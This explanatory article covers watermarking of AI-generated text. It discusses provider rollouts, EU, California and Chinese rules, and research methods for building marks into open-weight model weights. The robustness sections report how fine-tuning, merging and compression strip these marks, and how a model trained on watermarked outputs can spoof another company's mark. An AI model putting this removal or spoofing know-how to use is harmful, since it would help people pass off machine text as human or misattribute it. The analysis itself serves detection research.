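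The prediction that customers would leave came up again as soon as Anthropic announced its plans. A headline for TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* quoted someone who thought Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". Anthropic's rollout came close to the situation in OpenAI's 2023 survey, since Claude had a watermark for two months before ChatGPT, which still has none by default outside the EU. In December Anthropic was still marking text worldwide and had extended the watermark to older models, although the EU duty did not require it to mark text outside the EU. This suggests that any losses were tolerable, but the evidence is weak because limiting the watermark to one region may have been difficult or expensive.

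Ball also complained that providers can satisfy the law with a machine-readable mark that leaves the person looking at the content uninformed. Ball's example was a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat. That friend could at least use OpenAI's public image checker. The complaint is stronger for text from Claude or ChatGPT, because most readers cannot use the detector. Li defended the restriction with Aaronson's argument that cheats could use an open detector to check whether their edits had removed the watermark.

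Mistral accepted that danger and opened its detector to everyone. It warned users that the detector can flag unmarked text and may flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it.

A separate duty in the Act requires people and organisations that publish AI content to label it visibly. For text, the duty covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an article that Claude wrote and an editor approved without telling its readers, who have no access to Claude's detector.

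## Why open-weight models are hard to cover

Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the kind of watermark that Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral apply during sampling. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the developer of an open-weight model has to build the mark into the weights, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text.

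Users can change the weights of an open-weight model. They fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), merge them with other models or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and any of these changes can weaken a watermark even if nobody intends it. Merging is very common. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 40,000 merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

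Adding a watermark to new models also doesn't affect the unmarked models that people already have. A developer can take a model off its website, but the downloaded copies keep working. They become less appealing only as better models come out, and an old model may be good enough to write a school essay or a fake comment for many years.

### Training a model to imitate marked text

One way to put a watermark into a model's weights is to train the model to imitate another that is already watermarked. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The teacher used ordinary sampling-based watermarks. In one version, the student learned to match the teacher's altered probabilities for each next token. In another, it trained on 640,000 passages generated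 by the teacher.

The student model learned the red-green watermark well when the green list depended only on the previous token. In 200-token passages, the detector separated its text from human text almost perfectly. Text quality fell noticeably. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 11.8 to 17.6 when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Most of that increase came from the watermark itself, since the teacher's watermarked text scored 16.5.

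Aaronson's rule was harder to learn. When r depended on the two preceding tokens, the student that matched probabilities again produced text that the detector could recognise, though that text was more repetitive than the unmarked model's. When r depended on four preceding tokens, as in Aaronson's 2023 version, the detector ranked a passage from the student above a human one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The student probably struggled because it has no key and must infer the pattern from examples, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^18 different runs of four tokens, compared with 32,000 single tokens.

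One advantage of a learned watermark over the original is that it survives a temperature of zero, because training has changed which token is most probable. A sampling-based watermark relies on randomness that is absent at that temperature.

A rival can also copy a provider's watermark by training a model on the provider's watermarked outputs. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked answers from Meta's chatbot Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2-Chat refused every harmful request in their test, while the trained Alpaca-7B complied with 71% of them, and its harmful answers typically contained strong evidence of Llama 2-Chat's watermark. Detecting a company's watermark in a text is therefore weak evidence that the company's model wrote it.

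### Adding a keyed change to the weights

A developer can also add a watermark by editing the weights directly, without training. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, add a small random amount, positive or negative, to the score that the model's last layer gives each token in the vocabulary. These amounts are the key. Watermarked text contains more of the tokens with positive amounts, so the detector looks up each distinct token in a passage and adds up the amounts.

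Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker cannot remove this mark without ruining the model. The secret key is one direction among tens of thousands. An attacker who doesn't know it will mostly change the model in irrelevant directions, so cancelling the mark takes a much larger change than the developer made to add it. The gap widens as the vocabulary grows.

The proof assumes that the attacker's uncertainty about the original model is normally distributed and centred on the marked one. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only those last-layer amounts and that the text is unpredictable enough. Finally, it assumes that the attacker doesn't know enough about good text to build an unmarked model independently. This last assumption is hard to defend when capable unmarked models are free to download.

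In tests on OPT-6.7B with passages of about 300 tokens, the strongest attack that Christ and colleagues tried reduced detection to 50% only when the text's quality score fell to 0 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning was more damaging. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with this mark on general web text, detection fell from 98% to 24% with no worsening in perplexity. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning because it changes the whole model and adds new information about what good text looks like. Gloaguen and colleagues also noted that prominent open-weight models have no such adjustable amounts in their last layer, so a developer would have to change the architecture to use the method.

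*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small random number to each weight in one of the network's existing layers, and those numbers form the key. To test a passage, the detector calculates how each of these weights would have to change to make the passage more probable. If the marked model generated the passage, the changes tend to point in the same direction as the key.

A toy model with two altered weights illustrates the calculation. Suppose the key is (2, −2), measured in standard deviations of the added noise, and a passage would become more probable if the weights moved in the direction (3, −1). The detector multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, which gives 8, then divides by the length of (3, −1), about 3.16. The score is 2.53, above the threshold of 2.33 needed for a false positive rate of 1%. A passage with the direction (1, 2) scores −0.89, which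 is below the threshold.

If a text is independent of the key, this score follows a standard normal distribution exactly, no matter who wrote the text. The operator can therefore set the false positive rate without collecting samples of human prose. Guaranteeing that marked text will score highly requires stronger assumptions, mainly that small changes to the weights affect the model's scores nearly linearly and that the model has enough different things it could write.

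The added noise did little harm in Block and colleagues' tests. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1% with the watermark and 63.0% without it, while Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini scored slightly higher with it. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead alters the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The change favours tokens from one of several green lists, depending on the context. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. For each token, the detector divides the probability under the marked model by the probability under the original and takes the natural logarithm, then averages these values over the passage. A token with a probability of 25% under the marked model and 20% under the original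 contributes ln(1.25), or about 0.22.

OpenStamp detected at least 99% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate, with little loss of quality. In one of the same tests, GaussMark detected an average of 64% on one model and 40% on another. But OpenStamp lacks GaussMark's exact guarantee on the false positive rate. Its typical score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text, so a threshold that works for news articles may produce more false positives on students' essays.

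The developer also has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the change. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes models whose original weights are already public. They released marked versions of four popular open-weight models, but these can only be demonstrations, since users can still get the unmarked originals.

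### What survives changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the watermarking methods that existed in early 2025 on Llama 2 7B. They watermarked the model, changed it in common ways and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. The table gives the share of these passages the detector found at a 5% false positive rate. The merges blend the watermarked model with the unmarked original, which is a harsher test than most real merges.

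| Change to the marked model | Imitated red-green mark | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Short fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Longer fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Longer fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 51% | 66% |

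Each result comes from only 100 passages, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the effect of fine-tuning is far too large to be chance. Compression barely weakens the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning changes that behaviour by training the model on text with no watermark. The figures in the last row come from news-style passages. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the same models on mathematics, the watermarks were weaker, so a watermark fades fastest in the subject a user has adapted the model for.

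Training a model on more watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues increased the training data for a small GPT-2 model from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After the longer fine-tuning run on web text, the detector found 63% of passages instead of 47%, at a 1% false positive rate. Doing the same for a leading model would be expensive, and it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over.

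To help the mark survive merging, Scharff and colleagues temporarily blended the student with the unmarked original at every training step and trained the student so that even the blend would produce marked text. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised detection after one common type of merge by an average of 25 percentage points, and by as much as 51. Before any changes to the model, the detector found 98% of marked English passages at a 1% false positive rate. After fine-tuning without merging, it found only about 15–25% of marked passages on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

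Bakshi and colleagues report that OpenStamp resists fine-tuning better than earlier watermarks. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) takes OpenStamp's detector as fixed and calculates bounds on how much the evidence can change when someone modifies the model. An investigator could use such bounds to judge when a result is still trustworthy, but they can't prevent a user from making a larger change.

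### Whom the law reaches

The EU's AI Act largely exempts open-source AI systems, but not from the duty to mark their output. Under Article 2(12), the exemption does not apply to systems that fall under Article 50, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. A company that offers an open-source chatbot in the EU therefore has to mark its output, just as OpenAI must.

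The marking duty applies to systems, however, and a set of weights is only a component. If one company publishes only a model's weights and another uses them to build a chatbot for customers in the EU, only the second company has to mark the text, which it can do during sampling. It may rely on a mark already in the weights, but it remains responsible if that mark doesn't meet the requirements.

If a student writes an essay with an open-weight model at home, probably nobody has to mark the essay as AI-generated. The developer has released only a model, and the Act exempts individuals from users' duties when their activity is purely personal. The European Commission gives students' homework as an example. A propaganda operation has a weaker case for exemption, but an organisation that hides its identity is unlikely to obey a law requiring watermarks.

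To close this gap, the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice proposed that open-weight models have marks "encoded in the weights during training", according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Under the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories that provide models "are encouraged to implement watermarking at the model level", and the Code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also doesn't require the mark to be in the weights. A strict requirement would have been hard to meet because the known methods survive fine-tuning poorly.

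California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, goes further by requiring providers that license their systems to others to include a contract term that the licensee keep the system's hidden disclosures working. A provider must revoke the licence if it learns that the licensee has disabled them. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, bars sites that offer models for download from knowingly making available systems that lack the disclosures, starting in January 2027. The disclosures cover images, video and audio, but not text.

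China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to online services. They require labels in file metadata but only encourage watermarks, and they impose no separate duty on a developer that merely publishes weights.

Mistral runs its own assistant and also publishes open-weight models. It watermarks text generated on its servers, but the watermark does not come with the weights, which shows how little the current duty changes for people who download a model.

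### How much the gap matters

Suppose 80% of AI text comes from providers that watermark it, and detectors find the mark in 80% of that text. Of 1,000 AI-written passages, 800 are marked and the detectors find 640, or 64% of the total. The share of text from these providers is invented, but the detection rate is about what OpenAI reported for short, unedited passages on psychology.

This assumes that people choose a model without thinking about watermarks. Suppose instead that the writers of 200 of the 1,000 passages want to hide their AI use and all switch to unmarked models. The other 800 passages still come from marking providers 80% of the time, so 640 are marked and the detectors find 512. The share detected falls to 51%, and none of the detected passages come from the writers who wanted to hide their AI use.

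| Share of AI text whose writers choose unmarked models to hide it | Share of all AI text detected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 6% |

How much the gap matters therefore depends on who is writing. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email or a product review have no reason to avoid a watermark, and for them the figure stays at 64% in every row. The same may be true of many students, if Aaronson is right that most cheaters make little effort. For organised propagandists, the figure is closer to the one in the bottom row.

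When people switch to unmarked models, failure to find a watermark also becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. For example, a school might check 1,000 AI essays and 1,000 student essays using detectors with a 1% false positive rate. If nobody has switched models to avoid detection, the detectors miss 360 AI essays and clear 990 student essays, so 27% of the essays without a detected watermark are by AI. If half the AI essays come from people who have switched to unmarked models, that figure rises to 41%.

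Weight-embedded marks would mostly improve detection of text from casual users. Suppose half of the 200 unmarked passages in the original example came from new open-weight models with a mark that detectors found 80% of the time. Detectors would then identify 80 more passages, raising the total from 64% to 72%. People trying to avoid detection could still choose an older model or one whose mark had faded.

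Unmarked models also weaken the watermarks on hosted models, because a user can reword text from Claude or ChatGPT with an unmarked model. If every capable model had a durable watermark, the reworded text would at least carry the watermark of the model that reworded it.

### Detectors without a key and proof of human origin

A detector that looks for general signs of machine writing needs no key and no cooperation from the provider, so it could in principle recognise text from any open-weight model, including old ones. Block and colleagues can calculate GaussMark's false positive rate in advance, but nobody can do this for a general detector, because its rate depends on whose prose it examines. The final Code allows signatories to offer such forensic detectors as an extra and to restrict the results to verified experts, but says the detectors were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements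 when the Code was published. Forensic detection seems more useful for deciding which texts deserve a closer look than for accusing a particular student.

The alternative is to certify genuine material. A camera can sign a photograph when someone takes it, using the same kind of metadata that OpenAI attaches to its images. An open-weight image model cannot produce that signature without the camera's private key. AB 853 will require makers of new cameras and phones sold in California to offer this signing feature from 2028. Someone could still use such a camera to take a signed photograph of an AI image on a screen, and for many years most genuine photographs will have no signature.

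The approach is weaker still for writing. A signature can show who endorses a text, which helps a newspaper or government office prove that a statement is its own. It cannot show who wrote the text, since anyone can retype a chatbot's answer and sign it. A school that wants to know how a student wrote an essay would learn more from earlier drafts or a conversation about the argument, neither of which depends on which model the student might have used.
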